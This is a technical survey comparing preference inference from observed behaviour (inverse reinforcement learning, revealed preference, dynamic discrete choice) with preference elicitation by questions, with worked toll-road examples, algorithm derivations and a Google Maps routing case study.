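# Inferring Preferences from Behaviour and Eliciting Them by Questions: How the Two Problems Differ and What Each Can Recover

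## The two problems and the ideas they share

A program that plans routes, recommends treatments or controls a robot on someone's behalf needs an estimate of what that person wants. *Preference inference* means estimating this from decisions the person made for their own reasons, for example from a record of the mornings when a commuter paid to use a toll road. *Preference elicitation* means estimating it by asking the person chosen questions, for example with a questionnaire that offers the commuter imaginary tolls and travel times.

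Neither a decision nor an answer shows a preference directly. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, give the example of a friend who saw a comedy today. Whether we can infer that he likes comedies depends on what else was playing and what he has picked before. The approach they test models how preferences lead to a decision, then uses that model to infer which preferences most likely caused the decision. The same procedure works on answers, because an answer is also a choice from a set of options. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* uses a single definition to cover both a customer choosing a product and a survey respondent choosing a number from 1 to 5. Both problems need a *choice model*, which is the assumed link between what a person wants and what they do or answer.

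### Where the two lines of work came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy. Economists explained demand by supposing that people maximise utility, but they had no reliable way to measure utility. Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference* worked back from purchases to preferences that would account for them. Daniel McFadden modelled single choices statistically in 1973, and John Rust extended this approach in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use Danish car taxes to explain why economists infer preferences. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so researchers could not learn the effect of a lower tax from past records. They had to estimate what Danish buyers want from a car and then simulate what those buyers would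 do under other taxes.

Computer scientists reached the same problem separately. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function, roughly a score for each step of behaviour, from recordings of someone acting. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly avoided this difficulty. *Apprenticeship learning* aims to perform as well as the demonstrator, so recovering the true reward matters little. This suits a task like driving, where even a good driver would struggle to write down how much safety to give up for more speed.

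The history of asking people about their preferences starts a little earlier than Samuelson. In 1931 the psychologist Leon Thurstone asked people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be just as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. According to *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019), Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected from the floor that people cannot pin down the exact point of indifference between bundles of whole objects, and they doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour inside one. In 1942 Wallis and Friedman dismissed the approach. For about forty years economists mostly left it alone. Market researchers revived it under the name *conjoint analysis*, at first by having people rate the features of a product, and from 1983 by having them pick one product from a menu. McFadden then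 showed that the statistical methods he had developed for choices worked for these picks just as they did for real purchases.

Decision analysts had a different reason to ask questions. They advise one person facing one decision, such as a patient choosing a treatment, and need that person's utilities before they can recommend anything. In a classic question, the standard gamble, the person chooses between an outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the utility of the certain outcome is the p at which the person is indifferent between the two options. People find such questions hard, and answering hundreds of them is exhausting. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that fewer questions may be enough, because the best decision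 usually doesn't depend on the whole utility function. For example, the utilities of outcomes that cannot happen in the case at hand don't affect the decision. Researchers therefore began to study how to choose the questions as a problem in its own right.

### Utility, reward and choice

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual assumption is that a person prefers the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. This is called the *expected utility hypothesis*.

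This is enough for a single choice. For a sequence of choices, where today's action changes what is possible tomorrow, both economists and computer scientists use a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a *reward function* r(s, a) for the utility the person gets from that single step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *fragment* is a finite piece of one. The *return* of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

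G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A *policy* π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions, a planner needs the return to expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The usual symbol for that quantity is Q(s, a), and it satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. A perfect decision maker always takes the action with the highest Q.

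Real people don't, or at least they don't look as if they do. Two people in what seems to be the same situation act differently, and so does one person on two different days. A model that forbids this would have to assign probability zero to most real data. The usual repair is *softmax choice*, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)).

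The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, use this form to model the person they observe and treat β as one more unknown to estimate.

With two options the formula shrinks to the *Bradley–Terry model*. If A has utility u(A) and B has utility u(B), then

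P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (u(A) − u(B)))).

When β times the gap in utility is 0, the person picks A half the time. At 1 they pick it 73% of the time, at 2 about 88%, and at 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding a constant to both utilities changes nothing. Doubling every utility and halving β also changes nothing, so β has no meaning until the units of utility are fixed. Researchers normally model a *comparison*, a person's answer to which of two options is better, in this way. The options can be fragments of behaviour, with the return of each fragment as its utility. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from this set-up, with a robot that shows a person two trajectories and asks which they prefer. It then gives β a separate value for each feature of the trajectories, so that a feature the person ignored drops out of the calculation.

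There is more than one story about where the randomness comes from. One is that people make mistakes, and make costly ones less often. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula from another. Suppose each option carries an extra bit of value that the person can see and the observer cannot, drawn independently for each option from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. The person always takes the best option, private extras included. To the observer the choices then follow the softmax formula exactly, with 1/β as the scale of the extras. (In the sequential version Q changes slightly, because the person also expects to have private reasons in future. The difference vanishes as β grows.)

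The data may not show whether a commuter who occasionally takes the slow road does so by mistake or because she is in no hurry. An assistant acting for her should correct the mistake in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

A fixed β is also a simplification. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want, so their early behaviour is a poor guide to their preferences. In one of the paper's models, the person's policy approaches the softmax form only over time.

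### What actually differs

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis name three differences between IRL and the kind of elicitation common in user modelling and online advertising. (They use "preference elicitation" as the wider term, covering any estimate of a decision maker's preferences, and set aside the "active" kind in which the learner designs the questions.)

The first difference is that IRL deals with someone acting in a changing environment, while user modelling deals with static choices. This matters a good deal for how to interpret the data. Small, Winston and Yan (2005), in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists’ Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, studied the express lanes of State Route 91 near Los Angeles, where drivers have to set up an account and carry a transponder before paying any toll. Suppose a driver finds this as bad as losing 20 dollars, and the lanes are then worth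 a net 1 dollar a day to them, starting tomorrow. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the future gains add up to 99 dollars, so the return from signing up is 79 dollars. With a factor of 0.95, they add up to 19 dollars, so the return is −1 dollar and the driver stays out. The two drivers have identical tastes in roads but make opposite choices. An observer who treated signing up as a one-off choice might wrongly conclude that the more patient driver likes setting up accounts.

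Both watching and asking can involve static choices or sequences of actions. A robot that asks someone to compare two trajectories is asking about sequences, while a shopper observed picking a brand of paper towel is making a static choice.

The second difference Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw is in the goal. IRL aims to recover the person's preferences and also to find a policy that does at least as well by those preferences as the person's own. But almost any decision analyst would also want a good decision at the end of the interview, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis concede in a footnote that elicitation can have the same goal. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour often want a forecast and don't plan to act for anyone. The purpose of the estimate seems to depend more on the user than on the data.

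The remaining point is experiment design, the problem of choosing what to observe. They write that this problem "does not necessarily arise" in IRL because the observer is not assumed to have any influence over the person's environment. This point holds up best, and the word "necessarily" is needed because an observer sometimes does have such influence.

The everyday contrast between watching people and asking them combines several distinctions, one of which is who decides what options people choose from. This matters because everyday life offers a limited range of options, whose features are often correlated. Small and colleagues note that in records of real trips, cost and travel time tend to move together, which makes it hard to tell which of them drivers are responding to. A questionnaire can vary one while holding the other fixed and, as Guevara and Hess (2019) point out, can also offer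 alternatives that do not exist yet.

The two problems also differ in whether the choice has real consequences. Someone who ticks "toll lanes" on a form pays nothing and saves no time. The answers may therefore fail to predict what consumers do in a market, which Ben-Akiva and colleagues see as the central risk of asking.

It also matters whether the person knows that they are informing a learner. A commuter who suspects that her answers will help set the toll has a reason to understate how much she would pay. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot may slow down and exaggerate the important part, which helps a learner that accounts for this but misleads one that treats the demonstration as ordinary behaviour.

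These can combine in almost any way:

| Case | Who picks the options | Real consequences | Person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily choice of road | Circumstances and the road operator | Yes | Usually not |
| Survey about imaginary tolls | The learner | No | Yes |
| Fixed file of comparisons | Whoever collected the file | Usually not | Usually |
| Demonstration for a robot | Whoever sets the task | Often | Yes |
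| Learner changes the environment and watches | The learner | Yes | Sometimes |

In machine learning, the learner often gets a fixed file of answers from people who have already compared pairs of options. The learner didn't choose the questions, so if none of them involves a particular trade-off, it can't learn how people would make that trade-off, just as an observer couldn't if the behaviour never involved it. One algorithm can also use both a fixed file and questions it chooses. The method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains on a set of pairs that people have already answered, then asks a limited number of further questions, choosing each from a pool of ready-made pairs. Surveys can combine observed behaviour with questions too. Guevara and Hess describe how researchers often build the imaginary options around a respondent's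 earlier real choices, to keep the options realistic.

The method in the last row of the table uses no questions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching a person in two environments can determine the reward function up to a constant, provided the transition probabilities differ enough between the two. A learner that can arrange the second environment has designed an experiment, even though the person in it only acts as they normally would.

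### A commuter and a toll

Take a commuter who can drive to work free or pay 4 dollars for a toll road that saves 10 minutes. She pays on 73% of days. Let v be what a minute is worth to her, in dollars. The toll road is then worth 10v − 4 dollars more to her than the free road, and under softmax choice

0.73 = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (10v − 4))), which gives β (10v − 4) = 1, very nearly.

That is one equation with two unknowns. A value of 50 cents a minute with β = 1 satisfies it, as do 60 cents with β = 0.5, 45 cents with β = 2 and 90 cents with β = 0.2. Another thousand mornings at the same toll would make the 73% more precise but would not distinguish between these pairs. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely. Here v is only *partially identifiable*, since the data narrow it to a set of values (those above 40 cents).

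How much this matters depends on what the estimate is used for. Suppose the true value is 60 cents, but an assistant that chooses the road for her estimates it at 50. If the toll is 4.50 dollars, the assistant pays it, as it would if it knew the true value, so she loses nothing. If the toll is 5.50 dollars, the assistant sends her down the free road, and she misses a trip worth 50 cents more to her than the toll. This loss is the assistant's *regret*, the value lost by acting on an estimate instead of on the person's true preferences.

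Asking about a different toll can distinguish the two pairs. At 6 dollars, the pair (v = 0.5, β = 1) predicts that she pays 27% of the time, and the pair (v = 0.6, β = 0.5) predicts 50%. We can therefore ask her about a 6-dollar toll on enough imaginary mornings to estimate how often she pays. If she pays on half of them, the two roads must be worth the same to her at that price, so 10v = 6 and v = 0.6. Substituting this into the first equation gives β = 0.5. More answers about the 4-dollar toll would not have helped, because both pairs predict the same proportion at that price.

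Many real drivers, unlike this one, make the same choice every time. In a one-week record of SR91 commuters in Small, Winston and Yan's *Supplement* to their paper, 68% never used the express lanes, 19% always did, and 13% sometimes did. If a driver always pays 4 dollars, an observer learns that v is probably above 40 cents but hardly anything about how far above. The researchers pooled data from many drivers and added hypothetical questions. In one, which is close to the example, drivers chose between free lanes taking 25 minutes and express lanes taking 15 minutes, with a 3.75 dollar toll and fewer unexpected delays.

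The question about a 6-dollar toll helped because it added a choice at a second toll level. If the operator had raised the toll to 6 dollars and the commuter had then paid it on half of her mornings, an observer who never spoke to her would have had the same two equations and the same solution. The question can replace the toll rise if her answers follow the same choice model as her actions. Her answers can be more careless than her driving choices, because an even split gives v = 0.6 whatever the β behind them, but they must reflect the same v. Small and colleagues estimated the median value of an hour at 21.46 dollars from what drivers did and 11.92 from what they answered. If our commuter's answers likewise reflected half her true value of time, they would split evenly at a toll of 3 dollars. Combining that with her driving would give β = −1, which would mean that she takes the toll road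 on most days because it is the worse deal. A mismatch between the assumed choice model and how the person really chooses is called *misspecification*, and it seldom produces a result as obviously wrong as a negative β.

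## Working back from behaviour to a reward function

An observer who cannot ask questions has a record of what a person did in each state and, usually, the transition probabilities of the environment. Most IRL algorithms start with a guess at the reward function, compute how someone with that reward would act, compare this with the record, then adjust the guess and repeat. The algorithms differ in their criteria for a good match and in their assumptions about how well the person chooses.

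### The largest gap between best and second best

Ng and Russell began with an easy case in which the person acts perfectly. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the person's whole policy, including what they would do in states they never reached. The task is to find a reward r(s) for each state that makes this policy the best one.

The reward in the current state is the same whatever the person does next, so only the future can favour one action over another. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition. The person's action a* is best in state s if

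Σ T(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other action a,

where V(s′) is the return to expect from s′ onwards under the person's own policy. Since the observer knows that policy, V is just a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with each state weighted by how often the person will visit it (later visits count for less). Every condition is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can handle a great many of those at once.

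Too many rewards satisfy the inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every policy equally good. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from location A to location B. Perhaps they like B, or they dislike A. If they then stay at B for good, the inequalities reduce to r(B) ≥ r(A), which is consistent with both explanations.

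Ng and Russell's linear programme picks one reward function from the set by maximising the gap in value between the best action and the second-best, summed over all states. It needs a cap on the size of each reward, because the gap could otherwise grow without limit, and it includes a penalty that pushes unneeded rewards to zero. In the example, the gap in each state is γ(r(B) − r(A)). With rewards capped at 1 in size and a small penalty, the programme returns r(B) = 1 and r(A) = −1. It would return the same numbers whether someone strongly or barely prefers B to A, because the cap sets the size of the rewards.

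Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out two further weaknesses. First, the programme needs a good estimate of the policy in every state, which is hard to get for states the person rarely visits. Second, some environments have no gap to maximise. If every action has a duplicate with the same effect, as when every road has two identical lanes, the second-best action is always as good as the best. The gap is then zero under every reward that fits, so the penalty alone determines the result, and the programme returns a reward of zero everywhere, as if the person had no preferences.

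Ng and Russell also gave a version for recorded trajectories, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that data from human experts more often comes as recorded trajectories, since nobody can write down an expert's complete policy.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng also write the reward as a weighted sum, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s, but they do not try to find the right weights. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights in w add up to at most 1.

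With such a reward, the expected return of a policy is

E[w · φ(s₀) + γ w · φ(s₁) + γ² w · φ(s₂) + …] = w · μ(π),

where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *expected feature counts*, the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average. Because the weights are outside the expectation, the policy affects its value only through μ(π). Two policies with equal counts are therefore equally good however the person weights these features, provided they care about nothing else.

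Now suppose that a learner's policy π has counts within a distance ε of the expert's counts μ(E). The difference in value is

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ(E))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because w has length at most 1 when the sizes of its entries add up to at most 1. Lecture slides from McGill (2024) give a variant that allows larger weights. If the differences in all the counts add up to at most ε, the loss is at most ε as long as no single weight is bigger than 1.

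For example, suppose the expert's counts for two features are (6, 2) and the learner's are (5.9, 2.1), a distance of 0.14. If the true weights are (0.5, −0.5), the expert earns a reward of 2.0 and the learner 1.9. If they are (−0.3, 0.7), the expert earns −0.4 and the learner −0.3. The two sets of weights describe people with opposite tastes, but the learner's reward is within 0.14 of the expert's in both cases, even though the learner has not identified the true weights.

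The algorithm builds up a collection of policies until some mixture of them matches the expert:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

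At the end, whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the expert. A designer can inspect the policies and choose an acceptable one, or pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average counts within ε of the expert's.

Step 2 resembles IRL in guessing a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, but that reward is a poor guide to what the expert wants. In a simpler version that Abbeel and Ng also give, the new weights are the expert's counts minus those of the best mixture so far, so they reward whatever the learner still does too little of. As the match improves, the weights shrink towards zero, and their direction comes to reflect the leftover error more than the expert's priorities.

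The planner in step 4 needs a model of the environment or a simulator, and someone has to supply the features. If the true reward includes something that the features miss, the extra loss grows in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state. Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations that is enough. With k features and an allowed failure probability δ, it is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ).

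For 5 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 0.5 (a twentieth of the largest possible return), this comes to about 21,000 trajectories. That figure is for the worst case, so fewer may be enough.

The method does not require a good expert, which makes it widely applicable. But its bound limits how much better than the expert the learner can be, as well as how much worse, so a policy that matches a mediocre driver's counts is mediocre too. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire limits only how much worse the learner can be, but they knew of no conditions under which the learner would do better than the expert.

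### A distribution over rewards

To do better than the demonstrator, a learner has to distinguish the demonstrator's goals from their mistakes. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, approaches this probabilistically. It combines a prior distribution over reward functions with the probability of the observed actions under each one to produce a posterior distribution. The output is a set of reward functions sampled from this posterior, and the variation among them shows how much uncertainty remains. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method finds the single most probable reward function under a prior that expects most rewards to be near zero.

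Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis object to how the 2007 method scores a reward. In their reading, the score grows with the total value Q of the actions the person took, without comparing them to the actions the person passed up. If so, adding a constant to every reward would improve the score even though it changes no choice. (Rawat and Rust describe the same method as ordinary softmax choice, which would not have this flaw.)

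In their model, the reward function and the consistency β are drawn from separate priors. Together they determine a softmax policy, which generates the actions. The probability of the record is the product of π(a | s) over the observed steps, multiplied by the transition probabilities of the observed moves. Those transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel from the posterior, but the learner still needs the transition model to compute Q.

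No formula gives this posterior, so the learner samples from it. It draws a reward and a β from the priors, solves the MDP for that reward, and computes how probable the recorded actions would be. If they are more probable than under the current pair, the new pair replaces it. If they are less probable, the new pair replaces it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the current one. After many rounds, the retained pairs follow the posterior. The experiments used 10,000 rounds and discarded the first 2,000. A second sampler also estimates the rewards that the demonstrator received along the way.

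Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the samplers on 100 randomly generated environments for each setting. Some were random MDPs with four actions, each leading to about a quarter of the states. The others were mazes in which a move succeeded 70% of the time. The demonstrator followed a softmax policy, and they gave every method the same record of its behaviour. Each method estimated a reward function and produced a policy that always took the best action under that estimate. They scored each policy under the demonstrator's true reward by summing, over all states, the value it lost relative to an optimal policy.

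The first sampler beat the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was close to perfect, and it improved markedly with longer records. The second sampler beat the demonstrator only sometimes. Syed and Schapire's method performed close to the demonstrator's level but never above it. Ng and Russell's linear programme and the 2007 Bayesian method did not improve on the demonstrator on average and often did considerably worse.

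A learner that sees only the demonstrator's behaviour can still do better than the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other and β = 1. The demonstrator then takes the better action 73% of the time. A learner that has seen enough of these choices to tell which action is better can take it every time, and so gains an average of 0.27 more per choice than the demonstrator.

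The set-up made the inference easier, though, because the simulated demonstrator made exactly the kind of errors that the learner assumed, and the rewards came from the same family of distributions as the learner's prior. The result shows that the inference works when the model of the person is right, but it does not show that the method would improve on a real driver.

### Maximum entropy and its twin in economics

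Many policies can match an expert's feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is zero when a person always takes the same action, and highest when all actions are equally likely. Their 2010 method, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, selects the policy with the highest entropy among those that match the counts, to avoid assuming anything about the person beyond what the data require. A 2008 version used the entropy of whole trajectories. Rawat and Rust explain that this includes randomness in the environment, which biases the method towards risky actions. The causal version includes only the randomness in the person's choices.

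The solution is a softmax policy, and the algorithm finds its weights by repeating three steps. The *backward pass* computes values for the current weights, working back from the future:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

This is the planning equation for a perfect decision maker, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials has replaced the maximum. The policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), in units that make β equal to 1. The *forward pass* starts from the initial states, follows this policy through the environment and adds up the features it would accumulate. The *gradient step* then changes the weights in proportion to the mismatch:

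w ← w + α (observed counts − predicted counts),

where α is a small step size. If real drivers spend more of their trips on motorways than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Once the counts match, the updates stop. The same weights also give the recorded actions the highest possible probability, so matching counts with maximum entropy amounts to fitting a softmax model by maximum likelihood. In an early test on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the 2008 method correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes that it had not trained on.

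The change from a maximum to a logarithm matters when some actions leave more options open than others. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to one route home, while turning right leads to a second junction with two more routes, and that all three routes have a total reward of −3. Under the ordinary Q, left and right are equally good, so a softmax driver turns left half the time and takes each of the other routes a quarter of the time. Under the new equation, turning right is worth log(2e⁻³) = −2.31, so the driver turns left a third of the time and all three routes are equally likely. Rawat and Rust consider the first pattern a defect of Bayesian IRL, since it favours paths with few branches even when the rewards are equal.

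Economists had already derived these equations from different assumptions. In *dynamic discrete choice*, John Rust's extension of McFadden's model to sequences of decisions, people always take the best action, but each action's value includes a private term known only to them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models coincide. If the private terms follow Gumbel distributions with mean zero and scale 1, the expected value of the best option is log Σ exp Q(s, a). If the person has no private terms but gets a bonus equal to the entropy of their policy, the highest value they can reach is the same. Both models therefore have the same Q, the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of trajectories, so they can't be distinguished using records of states and actions.

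The difference still matters when an assistant chooses for the person. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0, and the assistant always takes the first. By the estimated reward, it improves on the person's own choices by 0.27 per choice, but this gain is real only if the person takes the second action by mistake. If they take it for private reasons, their own choices are worth log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31 on average and the assistant's only 1, so the assistant leaves them 0.31 worse off per choice. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis measure success on the assumption that such choices are mistakes.

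The two fields also developed different ways to save computation. Rust's original procedure, like maximum entropy IRL, solves the whole decision problem again each time it adjusts the reward. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided this by using the recorded frequency of each action in each state to work out what is likely to follow each action. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this leaves a fixed set of linear equations, which the researcher solves once before searching for the weights. However, noise in the frequencies carries over into the estimate.

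### Neural networks and adversaries

Maximum entropy IRL in its original form needs a list of all the states and a full set of transition probabilities. Neither is available for a robot arm, whose joints can take any angle. *Guided cost learning*, from 2016, replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network that learns its own. It estimated the predicted counts from sampled trajectories, which it reweighted to correct for the imperfect policy that produced them. After each change to the reward, it improved that policy by only a few steps instead of solving the problem completely.

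*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), also from 2016, drops the reward function and trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy to make this harder. The method needs samples of behaviour but not transition probabilities. It can imitate well, but as Kang points out, the discriminator compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state and action, not how much the expert values them. When the imitation is perfect, the discriminator gives every pair a probability of one half, which carries no information about preferences.

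This matters once the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. The GAIL policy failed completely. A reward learned by *adversarial IRL* (AIRL), a 2018 method, let the ant be retrained to crawl in a new way. AIRL forces the discriminator to score each step as

g(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

The term g is meant to represent the reward. The h terms absorb *potential shaping*, a change that moves reward between steps and leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof that g equals the true reward plus a constant requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. Economic choices rarely fit this, because actions such as paying a toll have costs of their own.

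### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to the world's roads. A state is a road segment, an action is a turn, and each step has a negative reward until the traveller arrives. Features include predicted travel time, distance, road type, surface and speed limit. The demonstrations are anonymised trips made with the app's navigation switched on. A summary of the work under another title, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Optimization*, lists 200 million states, 110 million trips and 360 million parameters.

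The engineers learned a reward rather than a policy because the same reward for each turn works for every destination, whereas a policy has to specify which way to turn for each destination separately. Google can compute the rewards in advance, store them and run a fast route search whenever someone asks for directions.

Training was harder, because every adjustment to the reward requires planning across the network. The team divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model. Google says in a post on the study that no region could be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all reasonable routes between a trip's start and end. The team also compressed the road graph and started the backward pass from the best route to the destination, which is already close to the answer.

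Their new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the softmax policy, which takes more computation, for the first H steps away from the recorded route and an ordinary best-route search after that. With H unlimited it is maximum entropy IRL, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with H = 0 it is a margin method derived from Ng and Russell's. The team could therefore compare all these methods on the same trips. The table gives the share of car trips, in a smaller set of cities, for which the predicted route exactly matched the driven route.

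| Method | Linear reward | Sparse linear reward | Neural network plus sparse linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin method | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

A hand-designed score based on travel time and penalties reached 42.7%. Allowing for noisy choices helped, as the gap between the margin method and the others shows. Which noisy-choice method the team used hardly mattered, and the richer reward function contributed far more than the new algorithm did. (The algorithm's main purpose was to control the cost of training.)

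The headline improvement in route quality, 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers, is a relative gain in exact matches. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% of trips with the hand-designed score to 49.6%. Overlap, the share of road segments in either route that appear in both, rose from 69% to 72%. The model still failed to reproduce about half of the car trips exactly, though many of its misses were probably close.

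A match also shows only that the model predicted the driver's route, not that the driver was happy with it. Since people made these trips with navigation on, some were presumably following routes the app had suggested. To that extent, the model learned from Google's earlier recommendations as well as from drivers' tastes.

### Dropping the model of the environment

Researchers have recently tried to avoid both the repeated planning and the need for transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) removed the inner planning loop by reformulating the value equation, which made estimation up to a thousand times faster and still allowed neural-network rewards.

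GLADIUS, which Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain proposed in 2025, trains two networks on a fixed record of states, actions and next states. One network estimates Q, and the other estimates the average value of the next state. The reward is Q minus the discounted average value of the next state. As Kang explains, choices reveal only differences in Q between actions in the same state, so its overall level has to be fixed some other way. GLADIUS does this by requiring one *anchor action* in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. Under further assumptions, including that the networks can represent the true functions, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain prove that the training converges to the right answer.

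Anchors are easy to find in some settings. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose study Rawat and Rust also describe, applied AIRL to people reading serial fiction, with the chapter text as part of the state. Because a reader can always quit, the researchers used quitting as the anchor and set its reward to zero. They then simulated other pricing schemes with the estimated rewards and found that charging for the most engaging episodes while leaving weaker ones free would keep people reading and bring in more money.

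A method that learns from observed sequences suits novels because nobody could write down transition probabilities for the next chapter. But Rawat and Rust warn that such methods still assume people's expectations are correct on average. A reader who quits because she wrongly expects a dull chapter looks the same in the data as one who wouldn't have enjoyed the next chapter.

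## Asking with Gaussian processes

An observer has to work with whatever choices a person happens to make. A learner that can ask questions can go straight to what it knows least about, so it needs an estimate of its own uncertainty as well as of the person's utilities. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Hold a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have.
2. Use the distribution to pick a question.
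3. Update the distribution on the person's answer.
4. Stop if no further question is worth the person's time. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The distribution is often a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) showed how to fit one to comparisons, and most later work on eliciting preferences with Gaussian processes builds on its model.

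### The model

Each option is a list of features x, such as the toll and travel time of a route, and has an unknown utility f(x). Under a Gaussian process, the utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution. Before the first question every utility has mean zero, and a *kernel* sets the covariance between each pair. Chu and Ghahramani's basic kernel is

K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × squared distance between x and x′).

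Every utility then has variance 1, so the covariance is also the correlation. With κ = 1, two options at a distance of 0.67 have a correlation of 0.8, and two at a distance of 3 have a correlation of about 0.01. An answer about one option therefore changes the estimated utilities of nearby options but hardly affects those of distant ones.

A Gaussian process can represent preferences that a weighted sum of features can't. Someone may like a room at 20 degrees and dislike it at 10 or 30. If temperature is the only feature, a weighted sum has to rate either the coldest or the hottest room highest.

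When the person compares A with B, the model adds a random error to each utility, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², and the person picks the option with the larger total. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Statisticians call this the *probit* model. It differs from the Bradley–Terry model only in the distribution of the errors, and the difference is tiny: 1/(1 + exp(−1.7z)) stays within about one percentage point of Φ(z) everywhere. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after several answers is proportional to the original distribution times one factor of Φ for each answer.

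The kernel builds in the assumption that options with similar features have similar utilities. This assumption fails when the features omit something the person cares about. If two routes have the same toll and travel time but one crosses a bridge that frightens the driver, the model gives both the same utility.

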